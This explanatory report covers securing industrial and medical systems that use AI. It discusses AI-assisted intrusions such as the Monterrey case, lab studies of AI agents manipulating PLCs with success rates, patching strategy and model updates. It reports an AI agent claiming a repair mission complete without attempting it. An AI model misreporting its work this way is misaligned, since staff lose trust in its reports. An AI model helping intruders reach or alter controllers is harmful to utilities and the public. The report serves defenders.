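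CISA later said it had seen malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed water systems in July, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*. CISA also said none of the attacks had caused significant disruption. Officials found no evidence that drinking water had become unsafe, the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States* reports.

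These attacks may not have required any software flaw. The FBI and EPA describe attackers "turning on and setting passwords", which suggests some owners had never used the password protection their controllers already had. Disconnecting the controllers from the internet would have helped those owners, but patches would not have. Neither the FBI and EPA's warning nor CISA's July alert mentions AI.

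### AI that relies on unauthenticated readings

Most of the studies of false sensor data described earlier assume that the attacker can already alter the readings. On a network that uses plain Modbus, anyone who gets in can alter them without breaking into the sensor or the AI server.

The AI server at the water plant may have encrypted connections and strict logins, but these protect a reading only after it has left the old network. By then a forged vibration reading looks the same as a real one. The historian also stores the forged reading, so it may end up in the next model's training data.

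Commands have the same weakness. Suppose the plant later lets an AI component change the pump's set point, and engineers program the AI server never to request more than 3.2 metres. An intruder can bypass that limit by sending a set point of 5 metres directly to the controller, which can't distinguish the intruder's command from the AI's. The controller therefore has to enforce the limit itself, with a separate safety system such as the float switch as backup in case an intruder changes the controller too.

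The usual compensating control is a protective gateway, a small modern computer between the old controller and the rest of the network. The AI server opens an encrypted connection to the gateway, proves its identity and sends a request. If the server is allowed to make that request, the gateway passes it to the controller in plain Modbus and returns the answer over the encrypted connection. CISA calls this "wrapping" the old traffic. The controller doesn't have to change. A gateway with suitable filtering can also allow requests to read data and refuse requests to change it, which is enough access for a maintenance model because it only needs to read.

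The gateway does not protect the plain Modbus connection between itself and the controller. Someone who plugs an infected laptop into that side of the gateway can send any command. So can someone who gets in through a forgotten modem, and CISA warned water utilities in July that operators, vendors and contractors may have installed cellular modems without documenting them. The gateway will also encrypt and pass on a false reading from a faulty sensor. If an intruder takes over the AI server, the gateway will accept the intruder's requests because they come with a valid login.

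A gateway is also one more device to attack. Trend Micro's *Lost in Translation*, an older study of gateways that translate between industrial protocols, found vulnerabilities in them and advised buyers to compare how well different models filter traffic. Rodda and Mavroudis call a defended perimeter around defenceless devices a single point of failure. A gateway next to each important controller leaves less unprotected cable than one at the entrance to the plant, but it costs more and gives staff more devices to maintain.

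### How AI has weakened the protection of obscurity

Obscurity used to give old equipment some protection. An intruder who came across the water plant's controller would have had to recognise it, find the manual and work out which memory address held the pump speed. Few criminals knew how, and most had easier ways to make money. Image recognition weakened this protection before language models did. Shodan's software labels screenshots from exposed operator screens as industrial. Rodda and Mavroudis note that identifying these screens previously took manual effort or produced many false matches. Language models can now help an intruder find the manual and work out the memory address.

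AI helped an attacker recognise industrial equipment during an intrusion at the water and drainage utility of Monterrey, Mexico. Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attacker's material in February 2026. *AI in the Breach*, by the operational technology (OT) security company Dragos, describes an analysis of more than 350 items, mostly malicious scripts written by AI. The attacker got into the utility's business network in January and told Anthropic's Claude to explore it. Claude found a server with an industrial gateway that passed data between the plant and the business network, and identified it as a valuable target. The attacker had shown no earlier interest in OT and had given Claude no background on it.

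Claude then read the vendor's documentation, put together a list of likely passwords and ran an automated attack on the gateway's login page. None of the passwords worked, and Dragos found no further evidence that the attacker got into the OT network. The attacker had access to the business network but caused no known physical effect. The techniques were well known, and Dragos thinks the main change was speed, because Claude identified the route to OT within hours, which would usually take a person considerably longer.

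*Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (AA26-231A), an August 2026 advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, describes attackers who use AI-generated scripts disguised as ordinary monitoring tools. The attackers look for exposed or poorly protected controllers in five Siemens families, from the old S7-200 to the current S7-1500, including versions built for safety systems. The scripts can read and change a controller's memory, and the agencies say attackers have done both.

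The agencies believe the attackers are studying their targets and preparing to disrupt them later. The advisory lists equipment damage and safety incidents as possible results but reports none. It doesn't give the number of sites the attackers reached or explain how the agencies know that AI wrote the scripts. The advisory is good evidence that the attackers gained access and are preparing for disruption, but much weaker evidence of how much AI helped them.

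Industry groups describe the threat in stronger terms. OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, from November 2026, calls AI-enabled threats to OT "no longer hypothetical" and says attackers are moving faster than traditional defences can. This fairly describes intrusion and reconnaissance. But Dragos, which would profit from more alarm, wrote in its Monterrey account that it had not seen autonomous AI compromise and disrupt infrastructure in real attacks. The August advisory, published later, does not report such a case either.

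### Laboratory attacks on real controllers

In September 2026, the security company Forescout tested whether AI could adapt an existing attack to a different controller. Its researchers had a program that took control of one controller made by WAGO, and they asked Claude to make it work on a similar controller with the same known flaw. Claude had analysis tools and a real controller to test on, but not the controller's source code.

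Claude succeeded with a lot of help from a researcher, who steered it away from dead ends, supplied missing analysis and switched to a stronger version of the model partway through. The final stage alone cost $535.74 in AI fees and took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days. Once the main obstacle was gone, Claude produced two working versions in 12 minutes. Forescout accepts that, for now, the same researcher could have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI.

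The researchers then tried to extend the attack into a program for controlling the device remotely. One of Claude's attempts wrote to the wrong part of the memory and destroyed the controller. The damage was accidental, and the experiment did not involve an industrial process. It still matters to owners of old equipment, because a clumsy attacker who only wants access could do the same to a controller that the manufacturer no longer sells. Forescout thinks an authorised agent making this kind of mistake is a more immediate risk than an agent deciding to attack. Forescout's earlier research included a transport scenario in which an attacker overrides the safety system of a movable bridge, but that attack took substantial expertise.

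*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could use network access to cause a physical effect without human help. It connected four commercial controllers, from Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi, to four simulated processes involving tanks and heaters. Five AI models tried each of the 16 combinations three times, 240 attempts in all. Each agent received the controller's network address, a description of the process and a harmful goal, such as keeping a tank more than 85% full. It had to work out the protocol and the meaning of the controller's memory by itself, within an hour and 100 actions.

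| Stage | Attempts that reached it, out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Found the controller's service on the network | 191 |
| Read valid data from the controller | 142 |
| Made a change that the controller accepted | 141 |
| Changed a value that the control loop uses | 137 |
| Held the simulated process in a warning state for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Held it in the harmful target state for 30 seconds | 75 |

The overall success rate was 31.3%, but it varied widely by model. OpenAI's GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 attempts, and at least once with every combination. Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded 15 times, Kimi K2.7 nine times, Sonnet 5 eight times and DeepSeek V4 Pro five times.

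Most failures came at one of two points. In 98 attempts the agent never read any valid data, nearly always because it couldn't find or use the Beckhoff or Mitsubishi controller's protocol. In another 62 it changed a relevant value but couldn't keep the process in the target state, often because the control program or its protective logic counteracted the change.

All 60 attempts on the Siemens controller got valid data, and GPT 5.5 reached its goal in all 12 of its attempts. The controller was an S7-300, the type that can't take Siemens' 2014 security update and appears in the August advisory. An unfamiliar protocol hindered the weaker models, but Zhou and colleagues advise against relying on it because the strongest model got past it on all four controllers.

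The results don't mean that an AI agent would damage a real plant 31% of the time. The agents started with network access, the researchers had deliberately left the controllers open to changes, and no operator was there to step in. Some of the harmful states were also fairly mild. The simulated tank's protective logic acted only at 90%, so an agent could succeed by holding the level at 86%, which would not make a real tank overflow.

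In 90 matched attempts on the Siemens and Schneider controllers, agents were more successful when the researchers gave them more detail about the state of the process. Among the attempts that changed a relevant value, the share that reached the goal rose from 44.2% to 64.0%. A plant that adds AI may collect more of this data and send it to more places, which may make it easier for an intruder to get. Zhou and colleagues recommend separating access to detailed data from permission to change anything. On their controllers, 141 of the 142 attempts that read data also made a change. They did not test any defences, so they can't say how much a read-only gateway would have lowered the success rate.

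## Patching software when the system cannot stop

A patch is a change to software that fixes a flaw. Office laptops often get a patch overnight within days of its release, without their users noticing. The same patch may take most of a year to reach a computer that runs a water plant. Some of that delay is due to neglect, but there are good reasons for much of it.

### The patch cycle in an office and in a plant

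| Step | Office laptop | Computer behind the plant's operator screen |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor approval | Microsoft releases the patch, and that is enough | The maker of the control software also has to confirm that its product works with the patch |
| Testing | IT staff try it on a few laptops first | Engineers try it on a spare system, if the plant has one |
| Maintenance window | Almost any night | The next planned shutdown |
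| Installation | Automatic, with a restart | Often by hand, while an operator watches the process |
| Rollback | Remove the patch or lend the user another laptop | Restore a saved copy of the whole system before the plant has to restart |

The maintenance window must include time for rollback. If the plant can stop for eight hours and restoring the old system takes three, engineers have to decide by the fifth hour whether the patch has worked.

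In their April 2026 guidance on zero trust, CISA and its partners discourage patching outside maintenance windows unless the risk is unusually high. They accept that a test system may cost too much for some plants, and suggest that those plants ask the vendor how it tested the patch. They want remote-access systems and devices at the edge of the network patched more often. These keep intruders out, and restarting a remote-access server may inconvenience a contractor without stopping a pump.

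The wait depends mostly on how often maintenance windows come. If a patch can become ready at any time of year, the average wait is half the gap between windows, which is six months with yearly windows and half a month with monthly ones. If vendor approval and testing add two months, the average delay is eight months with yearly windows and two and a half with monthly ones. If a plant moves to monthly windows, its vendor may therefore become the main cause of delay.

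### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

Patching faster carries its own risk, because a faulty update can crash the computers a plant depends on. On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike made more than 8 million Windows computers crash and restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. No attacker was involved. The update was meant to help the company's software recognise a new type of attack.

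CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a missing input value. The company's software checks activity on a computer against patterns in a data file, which CrowdStrike can update without changing the program. One type of pattern had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier files accepted any value in the last field, so the program never looked for the missing one. The July file required a specific value there, so the program read past the end of its list and Windows crashed.

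CrowdStrike had tested this feature, but its 12 automated test cases also accepted anything in field 21, and the tool that checked new files was built on the assumption that the program would supply all 21 values. The company then sent the file to customers without first trying it on a small share of their machines. Because the software loads early when Windows starts, many computers crashed on every restart, and staff had to repair them by hand. About 99% of the affected software was back online by 29 July.

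Mass General Brigham, a large hospital group in Boston, lost access to patient records and scheduling. TechTarget's *Global IT outage forces hospitals to cancel appointments* reports that the group cancelled all non-urgent visits that day but kept emergency care open. The article also lists Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, Cleveland Clinic and Mount Sinai among the health organisations affected.

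CrowdStrike now releases such files in stages, starting with a small group of machines, and lets customers choose where and when to install them. A plant with two operator screens can do the same by updating one and waiting a week before updating the other. The crash was caused by a data file rather than a program, so a plant should be just as careful with a new model file, which is also data. CrowdStrike's own AI models played no part in the failure.

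### AI software changes more often than plants do

The AI server at the water plant runs far more software than the two models. It needs a mathematics library, a library to run the models, a driver for the graphics processor, a web server and the smaller packages that each of these relies on. Different groups, many of them made up of volunteers, maintain this software and release updates on their own schedules.

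Suppose the server uses 40 such packages and each gets one security fix a year. Both numbers are invented, but they aren't unreasonably high. A fix then arrives about every nine days. With yearly maintenance windows, the server is missing 20 fixes on average and 40 just before the shutdown. With monthly windows, the average falls below two.

Engineers may not be able to install only the fixes either. Open-source projects often fix only their latest version, which may need a newer driver, and that driver may need a newer operating system. A new mathematics library can also add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding and so slightly changes the model's answers. The difference is usually too small to matter, but if the plant calls a technician when the pump's estimated life falls below 30 days, a change from 30.01 to 29.99 triggers a visit. Engineers should compare the model's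 outputs on a set of saved readings before and after the update. This is much less work than retraining, which changes the model deliberately.

The server for a maintenance model is best patched on an IT schedule, because the pump the model monitors keeps running while the server restarts. Patching is harder when the AI operates the equipment, as at the ENEOS plant in Yokkaichi. Staff there can switch the AI off and return to ordinary control, which would let them update it without stopping the distillation column. A company that buys an AI controller without such a switch can patch it only during plant shutdowns.

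### The cost of waiting

Now suppose that a serious flaw turns up in the plant's control software six months before the next planned shutdown. Stopping early to install the patch would cost $400,000. Installing it at the planned shutdown would add almost no cost, because the plant will be stopped anyway. A successful attack would cost $5 million. All the figures in this example are invented.

If the risk of an attack is steady, the chance that someone exploits the flaw within t months is

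1 − e^(−λt)

where λ is the monthly rate. At 1% a month for six months, the chance is 1 − e^(−0.06), or 5.8%. Multiplied by $5 million, this gives an expected loss of about $291,000. Waiting is cheaper than stopping.

At 3% a month, the chance rises to 16.5% and the expected loss to about $824,000, so the plant should stop. The two options cost the same at about 1.4% a month. Nobody can estimate the rate for one flaw at one plant that precisely, but the calculation still shows how high the rate would have to be before an early shutdown pays for itself.

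For most flaws the rate is probably well below 1.4%. In *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!*, Huff, Gandu and Novák (2025) put the number of newly disclosed flaws at more than 40,000 a year and the number with confirmed exploitation at about 200. But the rate can rise suddenly, for example when someone publishes a working attack, and a plant that has decided to wait should then repeat the calculation.

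The same formula shows the value of frequent windows. If the next window is half a month away, the expected loss at 3% a month is only about $74,000, so the plant can easily justify waiting.

This calculation doesn't work if the attack could kill someone, because it would add a death to the $5 million as one more cost, which a large enough saving from staying open could outweigh. The plant therefore needs a separate limit on harm to people, set beforehand and applied regardless of cost. Suppose the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a death during the wait, and one successful attack in 100 would also get past the safety system and kill someone. If the chance of a successful attack is 1% a month, the chance of a death over six months is 5.8% of 1%, or about 1 in 1,700, which exceeds the limit. Waiting still looks $109,000 cheaper, but the plant has to patch, reduce the risk in some other way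 or stop.

The "one in 100" is even more of a guess than the monthly rate. In its guidance on software changes in medical devices, the FDA notes that traditional statistics can't give the probability of a software failure. When nobody can estimate the overall probability of harm, the FDA advises judging the risk by severity alone. This cautious rule seems right for equipment that can kill.

### SSVC: a decision without a probability

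CISA and its partners suggest using decision trees to weigh downtime against the risk of exploitation. They name Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a method from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. In SSVC, the company that writes a patch and the plant that installs it use different trees because they make different decisions. The standard tree for those who install patches has four questions.

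| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Is anyone exploiting the flaw? | No sign of it; a public demonstration exists; yes |
| How exposed is the system? | Small; controlled; open |
| Can an attacker automate the attack? | No; yes |
| How badly could it affect people and the organisation's work? | Low; medium; high; very high |

Each combination of answers in the tree leads to one of four decisions: defer the patch, install it at the next scheduled window, install it ahead of schedule or act immediately. If anyone on the internet can reach a pump controller, attackers are already exploiting the flaw with automated tools and the harm could be very high, the decision is to act immediately. If the controller is well protected, nobody is known to be exploiting the flaw, attacks are impractical to automate and the harm would be low, the plant can defer the patch.

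An engineer can answer these questions in a few minutes without inventing a monthly rate. If two engineers reach different decisions, they can find the question they answered differently. When the first attacks appear, they change one answer and get the new decision.

The tree is coarse, though, because it doesn't account for the consequences of a shutdown or whether stopping is safe. Even if the result is to patch "immediately", an operator can't simply switch off a pump that cools a furnace that afternoon. SSVC lets organisations change the tree, so a plant could add a question about safe stopping. The plant also needs interim measures to reduce the risk until it can patch.

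### Virtual patches and spare controllers

A virtual patch is a rule in a firewall or gateway that blocks the messages an attacker would need to exploit a flaw, without changing the flawed software. Suppose an intruder can crash the pump controller by misusing the command that updates its internal software. The plant needs that command only during maintenance, so it can set the gateway to block the command at all other times without stopping the pump.

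In the invented example, a rule that stopped two-thirds of attacks would cut the rate from 3% to 1% a month and cut the expected loss from $824,000 to $291,000. Waiting would again be cheaper than stopping, as long as the rule cost less than $109,000.

Like any gateway protection, the rule doesn't stop attacks from an infected laptop on the controller's side. It can't inspect encrypted messages unless the gateway decrypts them, and an attacker may find a variant that it doesn't recognise. It may also block a command the plant needs, because one that operators send only once every five years, in an emergency, won't appear in a month of recorded traffic. Engineers should have the rule raise alerts for a while before it blocks anything, and ask the operators what they do when something goes wrong.

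A plant with two controllers for the same job can install a patch without stopping. Engineers patch the standby controller, check it, switch the process over to it and monitor the result. They switch back to the unpatched controller if something goes wrong, and otherwise patch it a few days later. The plant has no spare while either controller is being patched. If the running controller fails on average once every 1,000 hours, the risk of it failing during a two-hour patch is about 0.2%. The two controllers also have to work together while running different software versions, which the plant should confirm with the vendor first. CISA and its partners recommend redundant systems for this purpose, along with hot patching, which changes a program while it runs. Many small sites have only one controller and cannot do either.

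### Few vendors offer an alternative to the patch

Plant operators who can't patch a flaw want the vendor to tell them what else they can do. Huff and colleagues checked how often vendors provide this advice. Eight analysts went through CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, which had nearly 1,400 entries by the end of July 2025. They looked for the vendor's advice on each flaw and checked whether it included a usable alternative to patching.

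| What the vendor offered | Share of listed flaws |
|---|---|
| No advisory | 11.3% |
| An advisory with no workaround | 70.4% |
| A workaround too general to apply | 5.0% |
| A specific workaround that a plant could use | 13.4% |

Most of the advisories were ordinary web pages, which staff have to read one at a time. Only 12.4% came in the current standard machine-readable format.

The study estimates that 65.4% of the listed flaws could plausibly turn up in OT. Only two entries were for industrial control software. The largest group, about a quarter, was operating systems such as Windows and Linux, which run on operator screens and engineers' workstations. Much of the OT patching problem is therefore ordinary IT software that nobody can restart. The estimate is rough because an OpenAI model sorted the products into categories and the researchers then judged which categories occur in plants.

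The researchers next tried to fill the gap themselves. They worked out how attackers use each flaw and matched those techniques to known defences. This produced 252 workarounds for 198 flaws, and dividing up the network was by far the most common. The researchers rated the workarounds' expected effectiveness but did not test them on equipment. They call for laboratory trials, which seem necessary before anyone applies the workarounds to working plants.

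### Can AI agents make the repairs?

Small utilities don't have the skilled people needed to write and check these rules. In *APIOT*, ElZemity, Arief and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could do it. They built a network of emulated industrial devices with deliberately vulnerable software. Without human help, the agent had to find the devices, attack them, confirm that the attack had worked, apply a fix and check that the attack now failed.

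The agents completed this cycle in 258 of 290 runs (89%). In the main tests, successful runs typically took between 3 and 9 minutes, far faster than any utility's patch process.

The repairs were all virtual patches, however. The agents could add firewall rules, filter certain Modbus commands or limit how fast messages arrived. They did not correct the software in the devices, so anyone who got past these controls could still exploit the flaws.

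The agent checked that its attack no longer worked after the repair, but the study's main measures don't cover whether normal commands still got through, which an engineer on a real network would want to know first. A rule that blocks all traffic to a pump controller, for example, defeats the attack but also cuts off the operator.

A successful attack on these devices usually crashed them. Seven of the failures came on a network with three layers, where the agent typically crashed the first device and then stalled while working out how to reach the second. A crash is harmless in an emulator, but on a live system, an agent that proves a flaw exists by crashing the controller causes the outage that the patch was meant to prevent. An agent like this should run on a copy of the plant's system, and people should decide which of its rules to install.

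The most useful finding for anyone who builds such agents is that supervision by simple rules improved the results. All 30 runs succeeded when a separate program watched the agent, blocked it from repeating the same action again and again, and made it move on to repairs. Without the program, 27 of 30 runs succeeded, and in all 30 the agent at some point failed to check immediately whether an attack had worked. The model tried to repeat itself about as often in both cases, so the improvement came from the rules.

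Results also varied by model in ways that would be hard to predict. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded in all 20 runs on the two simpler tasks but failed all ten runs on a harder one. In those ten, it looked around briefly, then reported the mission complete without attempting the main task. Newer models may well do better, but a maintenance agent that reports a repair it never made is worse than no agent, because staff will stop worrying about the flaw. Something other than the agent should confirm each repair.

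### What US law requires of medical device makers

Hospitals usually can't write patches for their own infusion pumps and scanners, so they depend on the manufacturer. Since March 2023, section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required manufacturers to provide patches for devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA interprets "can connect" broadly enough to include a device with a USB port.

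*Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, a section of the U.S. Code, requires medical device manufacturers to give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing flaws after a device goes on sale. They must also supply a software bill of materials, which lists the device's software components, including open-source ones. For a device with AI, this list should include the libraries the model needs. When someone finds a flaw in one of those libraries, a hospital can search its lists to find affected devices instead of calling every supplier.

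The law requires manufacturers to fix known unacceptable flaws on a regular cycle that they can justify, and to fix critical flaws that could cause "uncontrolled risks" as soon as possible, outside that cycle. A risk is uncontrolled when existing protections leave an unacceptable chance of harm to patients.

The law sets no number of days for either. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, guidance reissued in February 2026, explains how manufacturers might choose. An internet-connected thermometer may need less frequent updates than a surgical robot, but the FDA warns that an attacker could use the thermometer to reach other devices. The law requires manufacturers only to make patches available, but the FDA also wants them to say how quickly updates can reach devices in use. A hospital that has 1,000 infusion pumps and can take 20 out of use each day needs 50 days to patch them all.

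These recommendations are not binding, and most predate the February revision. That revision mainly replaced references to an old quality regulation with references to its successor, according to Al-Faruque's *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR* (2026). DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA used a procedure meant for minor changes and clarifications.

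According to FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, section 524B doesn't apply to submissions made before 29 March 2023. If the manufacturer later makes a change that needs FDA review, the law applies to that new submission. Without such a change, older equipment, such as a scanner authorised in 2015, may never come under the law.

A routine security patch to a medical device usually does not need a new FDA review, so a supplier that blames the FDA for a missing patch is probably wrong. Many devices reach the US market through a 510(k), a submission that shows the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA says that a change made solely to strengthen cybersecurity is in many cases unlikely to need a new 510(k), and an FDA fact sheet states that manufacturers "can always update a medical device for cybersecurity".

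The manufacturer still has to test the patch and show that it doesn't affect the device's safety or effectiveness. An operating system upgrade, for instance, may interfere with the drivers that run the hardware. If the tests reveal a side effect, the manufacturer has to work through the FDA's other questions about software changes and may have to submit a new 510(k). The FDA also lists some security changes that may need a submission, including new encryption or login methods and changes to how the device receives updates. Under the FDA's 2016 guidance on devices already in use, patches for flaws that could plausibly kill or seriously injure someone don't count as routine, so the reporting exemption for routine patches doesn't apply.

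If a manufacturer replaces a flawed AI library in a medical device and the software still gives the same results on the manufacturer's test scans, the change is probably only a security patch. If the new library changes which scans the software flags, the patch has also changed the device's medical performance, and the manufacturer can't treat it as routine.

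## Correcting and updating the AI model

Engineers traced CrowdStrike's crash to one missing value and corrected it. Repairing a learned model is rarely that simple, because its answers depend on a large number of coefficients acting together.

Suppose a toy version of the water plant's maintenance model scores each pump as 2 × vibration + temperature and flags it for repair when the score passes 10. A worn pump with vibration 3 and temperature 3 scores 9, so the model misses it. Engineers raise the vibration coefficient to 2.4, which lifts that pump's score to 10.2. But a healthy pump with vibration 4 and temperature 1 now scores 10.6 instead of 9, so the model flags it too and a technician makes an unnecessary visit. With a real model, engineers can't tell in advance which other answers a change will affect.

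Sometimes the fault is in the ordinary code around the model, such as the program that resizes an image, and a normal patch can fix it.

### Five ways to respond

Suppose a researcher shows that a faint pattern in the corner of a scan makes a hospital's tumour-detection software miss large tumours. The hospital and the manufacturer have five options. The times in the table are rough guesses.

| Response | Speed | What it covers | Side effects |
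|---|---|---|---|
| Filter the inputs | Days | Altered scans that the filter recognises | Rejects some genuine scans |
| Narrow the permitted use | Hours | Every failure in the excluded conditions, including unknown ones | Staff or other equipment take on the excluded work |
| Restore an older version | Hours, if the old version still runs | Weaknesses that the newer version introduced | Brings back the faults that the newer version fixed |
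| Retrain | Weeks or months | The new training examples and cases that resemble them | May break cases that worked before |
| Switch the model off | Minutes, if a fallback is ready | Every failure of the model | Loses everything the model did well |

Like a virtual patch, a filter for this pattern may miss variants. The hospital could instead use the software only on scans that come straight from its own scanners, and have radiologists read scans on discs from outside clinics without the software. This also protects against undiscovered patterns, as long as attackers can't reach the scanners.

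Going back to an older version of the model helps only if the newer version introduced the weakness. Two versions trained on mostly the same scans may well share it. Software that only advises a radiologist is easy to switch off, but in a car on a motorway, a driver or another system has to take over first.

The hospital can combine these options, for example by narrowing the model's use today, adding a filter next week and returning to normal use once the manufacturer has retrained and retested the model.

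### Why retraining breaks cases that worked

Researchers call a case that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong a negative flip. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines the negative flip rate as

NFR = P(new model wrong | old model right)

In a hypothetical example, an old model classifies 900 of 1,000 scans correctly and its replacement classifies 920 correctly. The new model corrects 50 of the old model's errors but misclassifies 30 of the 900 scans the old model got right, so its negative flip rate is 30/900, or 3.3%. Accuracy rises by two percentage points, but a radiologist who had learned which scans the old model handled well would not expect the 30 new errors.

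*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) explains one cause. A classifier chooses the category with the highest score, and the margin is that category's lead over the others. Training the model on new categories can shrink the margins of the old ones, so a slight shift can change even answers the old model gave with high confidence. A manufacturer that trains the tumour software to recognise a new type of lesion therefore has to retest it on the types it could already recognise.

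*No Universal Signal* measured these regressions in language models by comparing each old version with a newer one, usually from the same family, and marking every question that only the old version answered correctly. It then tested whether signals available while a model is answering could predict the regressions, and found none that worked universally. A plant that updates its language model therefore shouldn't expect a general warning sign to identify the new errors. It needs to save its important cases and rerun them on the new version.

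The same problem can arise when the language model stays the same. The water plant's model uses a separate search model to find passages in the maintenance manual, and a better search model may still miss the right page for some questions where the old one found it. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures these losses query by query and cites earlier work showing that search results can improve on average while getting worse for individual queries.

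*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes several ways developers can reduce negative flips, including training the new model partly to imitate the old one, combining several models, and keeping the old model in use and choosing between the two models' answers case by case. Some researchers set a maximum negative flip rate, which may be zero, and train the new model to stay within it.

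A new model that imitates the old one may also copy the weakness that the update is meant to fix, so the developers have to exclude the altered scans from the imitation. Running both models takes more computing power, which a small device may not have.

### How many patients a retest needs

Revalidation is fresh testing to show that a changed system still meets its requirements. For the tumour software, one requirement is sensitivity, the share of patients with a tumour whom the software flags. Suppose the manufacturer expects a sensitivity of 90% and wants to estimate it within 2 percentage points at 95% confidence. The usual formula for the number of patients with a tumour is

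n = p(1 − p)(1.96 / d)²

where p is the expected sensitivity, d is the margin of error and 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence level. With p = 0.9 and d = 0.02, the answer is 0.09 × 9,604 = 864.4, or 865 after rounding up.

If 1% of the patients scanned have a tumour, about 86,500 patients must be scanned to find 865 with tumours. A hospital group that scans 500 patients a day would need 173 days. Halving the margin of error to 1 point would take about four times as many patients, and so would making separate estimates for four age groups.

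Most manufacturers would use stored scans of known tumours instead of waiting six months. This is reasonable if the scans resemble those the software will process and the developers never used them for training. But a stored test set becomes less reliable with repeated use. If developers test 20 versions on the same 865 scans and keep the highest-scoring one, part of its lead over the others is due to chance.

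Testing the old and new versions on the same scans gives a more precise comparison than testing them on different patients. Suppose the new version finds 25 tumours that the old one missed and misses 20 that the old one found. Measured sensitivity has risen by 0.6 points, but the margin of error is about 1.5 points, so true sensitivity may still have fallen slightly. If the manufacturer had tested each version on a different group of 865 patients, the margin would have been about 2.8 points.

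None of these calculations measures resistance to attack. A model can find 90% of tumours in ordinary scans and miss every tumour in scans with the faint pattern. After a security fix, the manufacturer therefore needs to test the model on ordinary scans to look for new mistakes, and on altered scans to see whether the fix works. The altered scans should include patterns that the developers didn't use in retraining, because a real attacker won't use only the published one.

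### Model drift and models that keep learning

Model drift is the loss of accuracy in an unchanged model as conditions move away from those in its training data, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or a plant fits a different type of bearing.

A frozen model changes only when its maker releases a new version. A continuously updated model adjusts as new data arrive, which helps with drift but makes the model easier to mislead.

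Suppose two alarms monitor the pump's vibration, and each goes off when the day's reading is more than 20% above normal. The frozen alarm uses a fixed normal value, while the adaptive alarm moves its normal value a tenth of the way towards the latest reading every night. If the plant runs the pump faster and vibration settles 25% higher, the frozen alarm goes off every day until an engineer resets it, but the adaptive alarm stops on the third day.

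If a worn bearing makes the vibration grow by 1% a day, the frozen alarm goes off on day 19. The adaptive alarm never goes off, even though the vibration has doubled by day 70, because its normal value rises along with the readings and the gap between them never exceeds about 10%.

An intruder who can alter the readings could raise them slowly until the alarm treats a dangerous level as normal. Automatic retraining has a similar weakness. If a plant's system retrains the model whenever the data appear to drift, false readings can both start the retraining and supply its training data.

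Engineers can limit the damage by setting bounds on how far learning can change the model. In the pump example, they might stop the normal value from moving more than 10% without their approval. For most equipment that can hurt people, a frozen model with scheduled, tested updates seems the better choice, because staff know which version is running and have test results for it. However, a frozen model becomes outdated between updates.

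### Protecting the update channel

An update channel that can repair thousands of devices in a week can also deliver a harmful model to all of them, so an attacker who controls the channel doesn't need to attack each device separately.

The main protection is a digital signature. The supplier computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key, and each device checks the signature with a matching public key before installing anything. The signature has to cover every file that affects the result. If it covers the model but not the settings, an intruder could change the pump's repair threshold from 30 days to zero.

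Old versions of the model also have valid signatures, so an attacker could install one with a weakness that the supplier has since fixed, and it would pass the signature check. Devices can prevent this by refusing any version number lower than the current one, but that also blocks legitimate rollbacks. The supplier can still restore an old model by reissuing it under a new number. If version 5 turns out to be faulty, for example, the supplier can sign a copy of version 4 as version 6.

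Staged release limits the harm from bad updates that have valid signatures. The new model can start in shadow mode, where it receives real data but its answers have no effect, and then move to a few devices before the rest. The first stage has to be long enough to reveal rare mistakes. If a new model makes a serious error once in 1,000 cases, it has to run on about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of making at least one. Someone also has to notice the error, which in a hospital may mean waiting for a biopsy result.

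A backdoor would probably pass through every stage of a staged rollout unnoticed. Staging also delays security fixes, so a supplier may reasonably shorten it when attackers are already exploiting the weakness.

For rollback to work, each device needs a copy of the old model and the settings and libraries it ran with. The supplier should decide before each release what result will trigger a rollback, because afterwards there is always pressure to wait for more data.

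### The FDA's change control plans

Many changes to a medical AI model would normally need a new FDA review. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to authorise a plan for future changes when it authorises the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without another review, as long as it follows the plan. The FDA explains what it expects in its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the three parts of a plan.

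The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make and how often it expects to make them. It also specifies whether software or people will make the changes, and whether they will apply to every device or only to devices at some hospitals.

The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update, and it sets the pass marks in advance. The guidance's earlier edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), advises comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest version. Comparison with the original prevents a slow decline. If a manufacturer compared each version only with the one before and accepted a loss of 1 percentage point each time, performance could fall by 5 points after five updates. A version that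 fails its tests must stay off the market unless the manufacturer can show that the cause was unrelated to the planned change.

The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, separately and in combination, and explains how the tests will control the risks.

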